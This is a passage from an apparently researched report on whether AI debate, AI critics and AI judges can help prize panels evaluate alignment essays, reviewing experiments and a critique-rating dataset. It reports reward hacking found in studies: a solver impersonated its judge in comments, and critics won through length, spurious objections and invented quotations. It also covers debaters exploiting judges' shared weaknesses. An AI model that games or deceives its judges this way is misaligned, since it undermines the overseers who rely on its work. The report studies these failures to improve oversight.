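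In their protocol, one system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true but does not have to say which claim is false. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that claim.

The estimator can give each of Alice's 32 claims a probability of 31/32, or about 97%. To beat these estimates, Alice would have to pick out a claim for which 97% is wrong, and she can't, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. The estimates don't need to be exact, as long as the prover can't tell them apart from correct ones with its computing power. Together, 32 claims at 97% each prove very little. If the doubts were independent, the chance that all 32 claims are true would be (31/32)³², or about 36%.

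The same arithmetic can defeat an honest argument. If the prover makes 100 true claims and the estimator gives each one 99%, the chance that they all hold is about 37%. The prover can show that one estimate is slightly too low, but this hardly changes the combined probability. The guarantee for honest provers therefore holds only for stable arguments. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary posted with the paper, describes these as arguments that don't depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities. According to the summary, the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without it, a prover still gains nothing from dishonesty, but an honest prover may fail to establish something true, which for a panel would mean a false rejection.

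One way to make an argument stable is to give each claim several independent pieces of support and go by the majority. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed post by someone who doesn't work on debate protocols, examines what happens when the pieces are not independent. It notes that Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol can't verify independence and list this as an open problem. Dependent support would be a common problem in conceptual essays. For example, a longer *Paid to Stop* might show that compensation works for a warehouse robot, a taxi and a chess program. If all three cases assume that the system has nothing to gain from disabling the button, they amount to one piece of evidence.

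The protocol has had little practical testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to follow it on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had matched the rewards to the theory. No panel has time to go through probabilities for dozens of claims anyway. But when a critic finds no definite flaw, the panel could ask which step the critic is least confident in and read that step more carefully.

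### Judges who couldn't read the story

In 2018, AI systems knew less than people about most subjects, so nobody could test directly whether debate helps a person supervise a more capable system. Irving and colleagues suggested imitating the gap in ability by giving the debaters information that the judge can't see, which in their words replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". Most well-known debate experiments did this with reading-comprehension questions.

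In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes the usual design of these tests. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. They argue for two different answers to a question about it and can show the judge passages certified as genuine. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

Two experiments with this design had clearly positive results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al.), people debated in free text while the judge asked questions. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer helped. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) did report good results with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading the debates, compared with 60% when they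 had only the question and the possible answers. The accuracy of weaker AI judges rose from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, which is consistent with the truth being easier to argue for.

Results were worse when judges could see more of the story. Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments in 2022 on the same collection of stories, with arguments written by people. One used a single turn of argument, and the other added a round of counter-arguments. Judges had limited access to the story, and neither format made them significantly more accurate. The debates were also shorter than Michael's and did not allow questions, so access to the text may not fully explain the worse results.

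Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, compared the two situations more systematically. They used AI debaters and weaker AI judges on reading comprehension and on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate beat letting the judge answer alone on the reading tasks, but the results were mixed on the others. Debate still beat consultancy, though this is easier to do when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

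Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of the gain in the hidden-text experiments came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. Suppose a judge would answer 60% of the questions correctly without the story and 90% after reading it. A debater who quotes the right paragraph can bring her close to 90% even if the arguments don't improve her reasoning. If she already has the story, debate can't produce that gain.

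Prize judges can read the whole entry, whereas the judges in Khan's experiment couldn't read the story they were asked about. A panel therefore shouldn't expect anything like Khan's 28-point improvement. Experiments that hid nothing from the judges are a better guide. In one of them, by Elasky and colleagues, a critic helped some AI judges, but further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit.

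Still, a panel doesn't know everything relevant to an entry. Someone may have proposed the same idea ten years ago and been refuted. An AI debater that finds the refutation and quotes it accurately gives the judge information she lacked, much as the debaters did with the hidden stories. This works only if the panel can reliably confirm that the quotations are genuine, as the experimenters could. Debate is less promising for long entries. A debater might help a judge who has ten minutes for fifty pages by pointing to the crucial paragraph, but Parrish's judges were in a somewhat similar position and gained nothing significant.

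### Training debaters to win

In all these reading experiments, the debaters had assigned sides, and one had to defend a wrong answer. In the 2018 proposal, systems choose their own answers and learn from winning and losing. Researchers have only recently tried this with capable models, and mostly in mathematics.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve competition-style problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the solver learned to exploit the judge, for example by writing comments that impersonated it, and the solver's accuracy fell while its scores rose. In a second group of runs, the researchers added a critic that earned points when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded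 correct answers directly. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak as training continued.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think this is the likely outcome of debate training unless the designers restrict the players. They limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions rarely did so by the end of training, and objected to ambiguous wording instead. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver's answers improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

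These judges were AI models, and people may not be misled in the same ways. But Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones in subjects where no one can check the answer. A panel should therefore ask how a critic model's developers trained it. A model rewarded for getting work rejected may object to every entry, regardless of its instructions. A word limit is an easy precaution, and the cable objection to *Paid to Stop* fits easily into 50 words, although some subtle flaws take more than 150 to explain.

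## Debates before people who already hold a view

The hidden-text experiments reveal little about judges who have already taken sides, as prize judges often have, because few people have a firm opinion about a story they haven't read. The judges of the AI Worldviews Contest started with very different estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, so the same essay must have looked far more plausible to some than to others. Two experiments have tested whether a debate can move people with prior views towards the right answer, or whether they just side with the debater who agrees with them.

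### Mainstream and sceptical judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true, first alone and then after an exchange with AI advisers. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. People in either group can get such claims wrong. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may still misjudge a claim about how well a homemade cloth mask compares with a surgical one.

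In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against the claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question both. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for only one side, which was right about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while under consultancy it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven percentage points from debate. Under consultancy, mainstream judges fell from 63% to 56%, while sceptics rose from 59% to 64%. Final accuracy was therefore 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges and 5 points higher for sceptics, though chance could explain the difference between these two gaps. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an overall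 advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

This was a fairly mild test of prior belief. The two camps were almost equally accurate before hearing any arguments, so a judge's general outlook can't have determined many of the answers.

The experiment is more informative about steelmen. Among judges who had the right answer and then met a consultant arguing for the wrong one, only 49% kept their answer, and among mainstream judges only 40% did. Every debate also had someone arguing for the wrong answer, but an opponent replied, and about 87% of the mainstream judges who started out right stayed right. A panel member who spots the cable problem in *Paid to Stop* probably knows more about the subject than the judges who faced a lone consultant, so she should be harder to talk out of a correct objection. But if she then reads a skilful steelman that nobody answers, she is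 in a similar position to those judges.

One-sided advice also corrected many mistakes. When the consultant was right and the judge had been wrong, the judge switched 75% of the time. Consultancy moved judges a great deal, whichever side the consultant argued.

### Starting from a false belief

In the second experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by Carro, Mester and colleagues, prior beliefs had more influence on the answers. The researchers chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that people have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, or that nobody has managed to do so reliably. Across the whole experiment, about half the participants chose the false statement.

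Participants then chose between two narrower statements, each fitting one of the general beliefs. In the aircraft example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market, and the other was that it paid for exploratory research and lost interest. After reading a debate on the narrower question between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, participants chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

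Of the 507 participants, 92 judged a debate in this way and 80 questioned a consultant instead. The rest took part in variations, some with several judges. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after, and its last row gives the results when groups of three judges voted.

| Condition | Began with the true general belief | Began with the false general belief | All |
|---|---|---|---|
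| Consultancy | 60.4 → 58.3 | 37.5 → 34.4 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Debate | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 41.3 → 57.6 |
| Debate, then a weighted vote (groups sorted by their majority's belief) | 72.2 → 86.1 | 19.4 → 44.4 | 45.8 → 65.3 |

Debate's overall gain was statistically significant, although neither half of the sample was large enough to show a significant gain by itself. After a debate, 19 of 92 judges moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and four moved the other way. After consultancy, 16 of 80 moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet judges' average confidence rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, than after debate, from 58 to 68.

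The comparison slightly overstates debate's advantage, because the debate judges started ten points lower than the consultancy group and had more room to improve. Their final score was only nine points higher than the consultancy group's, and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. People who began with the false general belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate.

The aircraft debate shows how a short exchange can correct a mistaken belief. The debater on the true side points out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. Anyone who believes this must accept that such aircraft have existed, and can then easily answer the narrower question. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn an existing belief. Their human judges did not hold their beliefs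 strongly, because the researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar subjects.

An alignment researcher who has believed for ten years that payment schemes can't make AI systems safe would probably welcome the cable objection to *Paid to Stop* and dismiss the two-point repair. A colleague who likes such schemes might do the reverse. Neither would be missing a fact like the one about Concorde, since both would know everything in the entry. A debate could still force each of them to consider the point they would rather skip. Neither experiment tests this, because all the judges were laypeople, the arguments were short, and every question had a known answer. Carro and colleagues also wrote their statements themselves and had no experts check them.

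Carro and colleagues also asked 89 other participants about a different question from the one debated, within the same subject. Accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, about the same final score as for judges who answered the debated question. They take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result is also compatible with guessing. Carry-over would be only partly good for a prize, because a judge who changes her mind about a whole approach during the fortieth debate will read the remaining entries by a different standard from the first 39.

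Judges were more often correct when they were highly confident. Across the debate and discussion conditions, 61% of the judgments made after a debate were correct. Judges reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 for 28% of these judgments, and 75% of those were correct. A panel could collect such ratings in seconds and reread the entries its judges are least sure about.

Replacing the human judges with AI models would save far more time, but the results were poor. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which just missed statistical significance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers instructed Sonnet to hold the false general belief, debate reduced its accuracy from 13% to 8%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their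 training, so the debaters had little to teach them. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only a judge who is worse than the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Voting and talking it over

Prizes are usually judged by panels. To see what a panel would have decided, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the study's best result for human judges.

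A vote exaggerates whichever way the individual judges lean. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For *p* = 0.6 this gives about 0.65, and for *p* = 0.4 it gives about 0.35. So voting helps only after something else, such as a debate, has made the typical judge right more often than wrong. The last row of the table shows that groups in which most members began with the false belief improved greatly but still reached the wrong verdict 56% of the time. A panel drawn mainly from a mistaken school of thought would have the same problem.

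In another condition, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, but this did not make them more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. These were strangers in an online chat room, and specialists with an hour to talk might learn more from each other. Still, a panel short of time could vote first and discuss only the close cases.

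Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss debates in panels, and judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In one set of discussions, they used three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing two to hold one general belief and the third to hold the opposite one. The three read the debate and then discussed it. A minority judge with the true belief and the right answer gave up that answer in 26% of cases, while one with the false belief and the wrong answer switched to the right one in only 18%. In panels of seven copies, the rates were 17% and 9%. The minority judges with the true belief were nonetheless the more confident ones.

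This could mean that the wrong answers were more persuasive, which would count against the hope behind the original debate proposal that lies are harder to defend than to refute. But Carro and colleagues also suggest that the models may have stuck more firmly to a false belief that their instructions told them to hold. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The imbalance reversed when the panels contained different models with different invented backgrounds. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges abandoned a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. Results for panels of three shifted in the same direction, but too weakly to rule out chance. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of mixing models from that of the invented backgrounds.

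Pressure to agree made things worse. When three identical judges had to reach a consensus, those in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 25% when they were free to differ. Accuracy fell from 93% to 82% on panels whose majority held the true belief. In the human discussions, about as many people moved to the wrong answer as to the right one, so human panels may not behave this way. Even so, recording every judge's score before the discussion and not requiring unanimity would be easy precautions.

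There is also a theoretical case for mixed panels. As Carro and colleagues describe it, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argues that dishonest debaters could win if judges make systematic errors, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. An error is systematic if judges make it predictably, for instance by trusting any argument that contains an equation. Suppose three judges are each fooled by 30% of flawed entries. If they are fooled independently, a majority vote passes about 22% of the flawed entries. If they are all fooled by the same entries because they all trust equations, the vote still passes 30%, and would do so even with seven such judges. Similarly, Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from enlarging AI panels from three to seven.

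Debaters trained to win will look for shared weaknesses like this. The debaters in Carro's experiment had no such training and argued for assigned statements, so the results show how panels perform on average, but not how they would perform against an opponent that had learned their weaknesses.

### When one side is argued better

Both experiments kept the two sides equally matched by using two copies of one model as the advocates. A prize panel might have a critic trained for months and a defender that was just a general-purpose chatbot with instructions. Even two copies of one model may not be equally good on every topic. According to an earlier paper by Carro and others, AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue in line with their own beliefs. If a model leans towards one school of alignment research, that school could have the better advocate in every debate.

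A better advocate can have a large advantage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for positions on British policy in text chats with members of the public. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight more hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, and were still less persuasive than the AI.

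The AI's advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at a human pace and in messages of about 50 words, instead of its usual 294. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted their success better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense of how much their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

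These conversations differ from a prize debate in three ways. The participants were members of the public, not policy experts, and people who knew more about an issue were somewhat less affected by the AI's advantage. Policy opinions also can't be checked against an answer key, so a shift in opinion isn't necessarily an error. Most importantly, nobody argued back, so each conversation was like a consultancy or a lone steelman. These conversations therefore can't show how much of the effect would remain after a reply.

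Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. A panel that votes right after reading a debate does so while the effect is strongest. Scoring some entries again later might reveal verdicts that depended on the presentation, but judges of most prizes have only days or weeks, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure how much of the effect fades in that time.

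Equal word limits would stop one side from winning by volume, but not by better wording. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes judging a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. By that standard, letting both sides speak is not enough. If the most persuasive claim about *Paid to Stop* is that it removes the system's motive to resist, the panel will pass a flawed entry even though the debate included the cable objection.

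Whether that happens depends mostly on whether the judge can check the decisive point herself. Where she can't, as in the dispute over a faked sensor, she has little to go on except how well each side argues, so the better advocate has the advantage. A panel could test for this by using two different models as debaters and repeating some debates with the models' sides swapped. If the verdict changes after the swap, the judges are responding to the debater rather than the entry.

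## Expert ratings of critiques in philosophy and AI safety

A judge who reads a critique still has to decide whether it is right. AI-Plans.com, a website about plans for AI alignment, ran into this problem in 2023 after holding a "critique-a-thon" in which participants wrote and refined more than 40 critiques of such plans. Kabir Kumar, the site's founder, publicly asked for more judges for the final 11, even though a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, a facilitator of AI governance courses and some independent alignment researchers had already helped. A prize panel that requests an AI critique of every entry would likewise have to assess one critique per entry.

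The most detailed evidence on whether experts can assess critiques consistently comes from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated arguments. The 52 critiques that their raters discussed for seven to eight hours are a small part of the dataset.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but people on both sides often agree about which arguments are important. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask experts to rate how good a critique is without deciding which side is right. One of their examples is utilitarianism, roughly the view that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being. Nobody can prove or disprove it, but a rater can say that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is sensible, or that it is nearly irrelevant because the author has limited the theory to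 finite cases. Since the rating depends on what the author wrote, Cooper and colleagues always show raters a critique together with the text it attacks, which they call the position.

Prize judges can make the same kind of judgment. Nobody knows how to guarantee that powerful AI systems will let people shut them down, but a careful reader can still see that the cable objection defeats *Paid to Stop* as written.

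The 2025 paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions taken from books, blogs, students' philosophy essays and other sources. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The positions range from single lines to essays of many pages. According to the announcement *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, only a small minority of the early items were about AI safety or decision theory. The researchers planned to add more, but the ratings in the 2025 paper are better evidence about philosophical argument in general than about alignment proposals.

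Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1. Cooper and colleagues measure how far apart two raters are by multiplying the difference in each score by its weight, given in the last column of the table, and adding up the results.

| Score | What the rater decides | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | 0.2 for centrality × strength |
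| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | (included above) |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | 0.1 |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can tell what the critique means | 0.1 |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument | 0.05 |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection | 0.05 |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | 0.5 |

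If a critique is too unclear to rate properly (a clarity score below 0.5), they compare only the clarity and overall scores and give each half the weight.

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how much a critique damages the position. If the product is *p*, a reader who had fully believed the position should now believe it with probability 1 − *p*. A product of 0.25 should leave that reader 75% confident.

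Cooper and colleagues use the product of centrality and strength because raters who interpret an objection differently can disagree about both scores and still get similar products. For example, one mistaken objection to *Paid to Stop* is that nobody can know how many parcels the system would have sorted after noon. One rater might take this as an attack on the claim that the designers know the exact number. The objection refutes that claim, so its strength is close to 1, but the entry never makes the claim, so its centrality is close to 0. Another rater might take it as an attack on the payment rule, and give it a centrality close to 1 because the rule is central to the entry, but a strength close to 0 because the rule survives. Both products are close to 0. Cooper and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity so often that they stopped trying to resolve disagreements about either score alone.

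The cable objection would score close to 1 on both. The two-point repair wouldn't lower its score, because raters are told to give full credit for finding a loophole in an alignment technique, even one that is easy to close. So a high score means only that an entry fails as it stands.

Raters also don't lower a critique's strength rating for unrelated mistakes. A critique with one sound refutation and nine wrong objections is rated as strong as the refutation alone, and loses points only for correctness and usually overall. That makes sense for measuring damage to the position, but the wrong objections matter more for a panel because judges would have to check them all, as with the invented bugs in code review.

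### An objection to the wrong premise

One of the positions in LMCA claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. In slightly different words, it runs:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One short critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it full marks for centrality and clarity, but overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The objection is mistaken because premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. A reader can accept that she believes it without accepting that Bertie has any obligation.

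Another critique objects to premise 2. Anyone who accepts that all her beliefs are true must accept that whenever she thinks somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument already had a moral premise. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, a 2025 AI model, gave the objection to premise 1 an overall score of 0.9. It correctly identified the premise as describing a belief, but still judged that the premise "smuggles in" moral content. A tired judge could easily make the same mistake, because the two critiques differ only in where they place the supposed hidden "ought".

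A weak critique of a flawed entry can also do harm when the judge correctly rejects it. Suppose she reads only the objection to premise 1 and rejects it. She may then conclude that the argument has survived criticism, although it fails for a closely related reason. Without the critique, she might have looked harder at premise 2.

### How far the raters agree

Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 of the critiques in the 2025 paper, and their scores differed by 0.139 on average by the weighted measure. Two other raters, who each shared more than 100 critiques with Cooper, differed from her by 0.151 and 0.159. On the same three sets, GPT-5, the best AI judge in the paper, differed from Cooper by between 0.204 and 0.211. The experts agreed with Cooper more closely than the model did, though the differences between them were not trivial.

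Cooper and colleagues also report some direct evidence that people can rate an argument without settling the underlying question. In the long discussion of 52 critiques, raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. Most large disagreements arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or differed on how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. Discussion usually brought their ratings to within 0.3 of each other.

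It failed to do so in three cases. One involved a proposal that governments should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Oesterheld gave it 0.13 overall, and Alexander Kastner, another rater, gave it 0.70. They disagreed about how far the objection was "priced in", meaning that anyone making such a proposal would obviously have thought of it already. Alignment panels can expect the same dispute over objections such as the one about the faked sensor.

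Another disagreement was about how convincing a thought experiment was. Raters' intuitions often match the conclusions they already hold, so their ratings of such arguments may partly reflect whether they accept the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues found this kind of disagreement less common than differences of interpretation, but they accept that other raters might have given different results. Their raters shared one detailed set of instructions and discussed their disagreements. A prize panel of people from rival schools, with no shared instructions, would probably agree less.

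LMCA also depends heavily on Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the later version. An AI judge's score on the dataset therefore mostly measures how closely it agrees with her. She rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the best AI judges, which may have brought some of her scores closer to theirs.

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, found weaker agreement on a simpler kind of critique. They started with short definitions of 20 everyday concepts. An AI model had to describe a case that a definition gets wrong, a second copy of the model repaired the definition, and the process repeated. For example, one definition of a game was "an activity done for fun." The model's counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself but is still playing a game. All five human raters, the two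 researchers and three philosophy graduate students, accepted this. Most rejected a later counterexample about children's make-believe with no fixed rules, because they did not think such play was a game.

Any two of the five gave the same verdict on between 57% and 78% of 60 counterexamples. That sounds better than it is. On average the raters accepted 32% of the counterexamples, and two people who accepted 32% at random would agree about 56% of the time. Drucker and Mahowald correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

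κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Between pairs of people it ranged from 0.10 to 0.38.

These results are discouraging, because a concrete counterexample should be one of the easiest critiques to check. But whether make-believe is a game depends on how broadly each person uses the word "game". The cable objection doesn't depend on the meaning of a word, so judges should agree about it more easily. A panel can expect lower agreement when an objection depends on what counts as "deception", "control" or "consent".

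### AI models as authors and judges of critiques

AI models wrote 478 of the critiques in the 2025 paper, about half, and these were disproportionately weak. The raters did not see who had written each critique, though they could often guess. To get the AI critiques, Cooper and colleagues had models write a large number and had their best AI judges rate them. They mainly looked for critiques on which the judges disagreed, added some that the judges had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. This was a good way to find hard test cases, but it also favours critiques that sound better than they are. Because the sample was not random, a panel can't use the results to estimate how often a current critic model would write a worthless critique.

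Cooper and colleagues describe how a model sometimes makes a correct point and then continues in a way that suggests it did not understand it. Raters disagreed about how much credit this deserves. A panel can be more generous, since a confused critique still helps if it leads a judge to a real flaw. Very short critiques have the opposite problem. A knowledgeable reader may see a good objection in a vague sentence, so a strict word limit can hide a critic's lack of understanding.

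Drucker and Mahowald's experiment suggests that asking a critic to keep going quickly becomes less useful. Claude Opus 4.5, judging counterexamples written by copies of itself, accepted 69% of those aimed at the original definitions but only 17% to 30% from the sixth round onwards. Part of the decline is natural, since the repairs had removed the easy targets. In a longer version with three different models, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average over 50 rounds, mostly through added lists of exceptions, but their accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. A defender in a long debate might do the same to *Paid to Stop*, adding another payment for every way of disabling the button.

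Opus was also much more lenient than the human raters. It accepted 60% of the 60 counterexamples, almost twice their average. In 96 of the 108 cases where an individual rater disagreed with Opus, Opus had accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected. In judging the counterexample about make-believe, it appealed to the opinions of psychologists and game theorists, which would earn no credit for strength in LMCA. Yet its verdicts matched the human majority with a kappa of 0.42, higher than between any two raters. It seems to have had a reasonable sense of which counterexamples were better, but accepted too many. Since Opus was judging its own model's work, the experiment can't show whether it would be as lenient towards another model's.

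More recent models are better judges of arguments. The Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues launched in August 2026, combines three tests. LMCA makes up 60% of the score. Another 20% depends on whether a model's opinions are consistent, so that it never considers *A* and *B* together more likely than *A* alone. The last 20% comes from multiple-choice questions in decision theory. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1, on a scale where random guessing scores 0. Human ratings are noisy, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. This puts the ceiling for the whole index at about

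0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

Scores had risen at a steady rate since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. Models released since the index appeared may already have passed 73.6.

A panel choosing an AI judge should not rely on the index alone. The index doesn't yet measure how well a model writes critiques, and a good LMCA score doesn't rule out the kind of leniency that Drucker and Mahowald found. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model that rated every critique 0.1 too high would therefore get the same score as one that matched the experts exactly.

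LMCA's developers have also tried to train a better judge, as *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes. They had Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, rate each critique with a single digit. Its score for a critique was the average of the ten possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Training moved those probabilities towards the expert's rating, with a smaller penalty for near misses. Training on a few hundred rated critiques closed about half the model's gap with Claude Opus 4.8.

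Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test used critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by AI models and 42 by people. Before training, the model rated 29% of the AI-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that high.

The untrained model may have scored fluent, confident writing as if it were good reasoning. Another possible explanation is that some of the model-written critiques were chosen for the dataset because AI judges had rated them highly. The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers had the critiques reworded, so it had not just memorised particular phrases, but it could still be relying on superficial features that survive rewording. These figures also cover only worthless critiques, so the trained model might just be giving fewer high scores to critiques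 of any quality. However, that would not explain why it also got better at ranking them.

### Filtering critiques before the panel sees them

LMCA's expert raters needed 5 to 15 minutes on average for a short critique of a short position, and sometimes more than 30 minutes for other items. Prize judges don't have to give seven scores, and simple objections like the one about the cable take less time to check. But a panel still has to plan for this work, so it may be tempted to have an AI judge discard the bad critiques first.

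Such a filter can pass a worthless critique or discard a good one. The untrained Qwen model illustrates the danger of passing worthless critiques. Suppose an entry is sound, a critic model writes ten worthless critiques of it, and the filter passes any critique that it scores at 0.9 or higher. If each has a 29% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.71¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

The panel would then see a critique with the filter's highest recommendation for almost every sound entry. The real proportion might be lower, because critiques of the same entry tend to share faults and because the 29% comes from critiques chosen partly for fooling AI judges. The trained model had no failures among 58 critiques, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, which would let at least one worthless critique through for about 40% of sound entries.

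The more candidates a critic generates, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring critique exploits a weakness in the filter. Training the critic to get high scores from the filter would be even riskier. The trained judge's developers expect such exploitation to be a major challenge if anyone uses it that way.

A filter that discards good critiques is harder to detect. If it made Opus 4's mistake about Aunt Dahlia and also underrated the better critique, the judges would receive the objection to premise 1 but not the one to premise 2. They might reject the bad objection and pass the flawed argument, with no sign that a better objection had been discarded. The filter would also repeat its mistakes across the whole contest. Cooper and colleagues worried that safety training might make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, but their model rankings followed general ability and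 showed no clear sign of this. If a filter did have that weakness, it would discard the same kind of unorthodox objection to every entry.

A panel can limit the damage by using the AI judge to rank critiques instead of deleting them. This fits Opus's results in the Counterexample Game, where it compared counterexamples more reliably than it decided which were good enough. Human judges would read the top-ranked critique and could open the others if it turned out to be wrong. Using different models as the AI judge and the critic would also make sense, in case a model rates its own critiques too leniently.

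The organisers could test the filter before the contest by adding known good critiques, such as the cable objection, to a batch of worthless ones and counting how many it ranks near the top. During the contest, a judge could rate a random sample of the lowest-ranked critiques. Rating twelve short critiques at 5 to 15 minutes each would take one to three hours, and a single strong objection among them would be reason enough to reread the rest.

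## How far AI safety researchers agree about research proposals

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored short research proposals. Before any discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Rating 135 proposals

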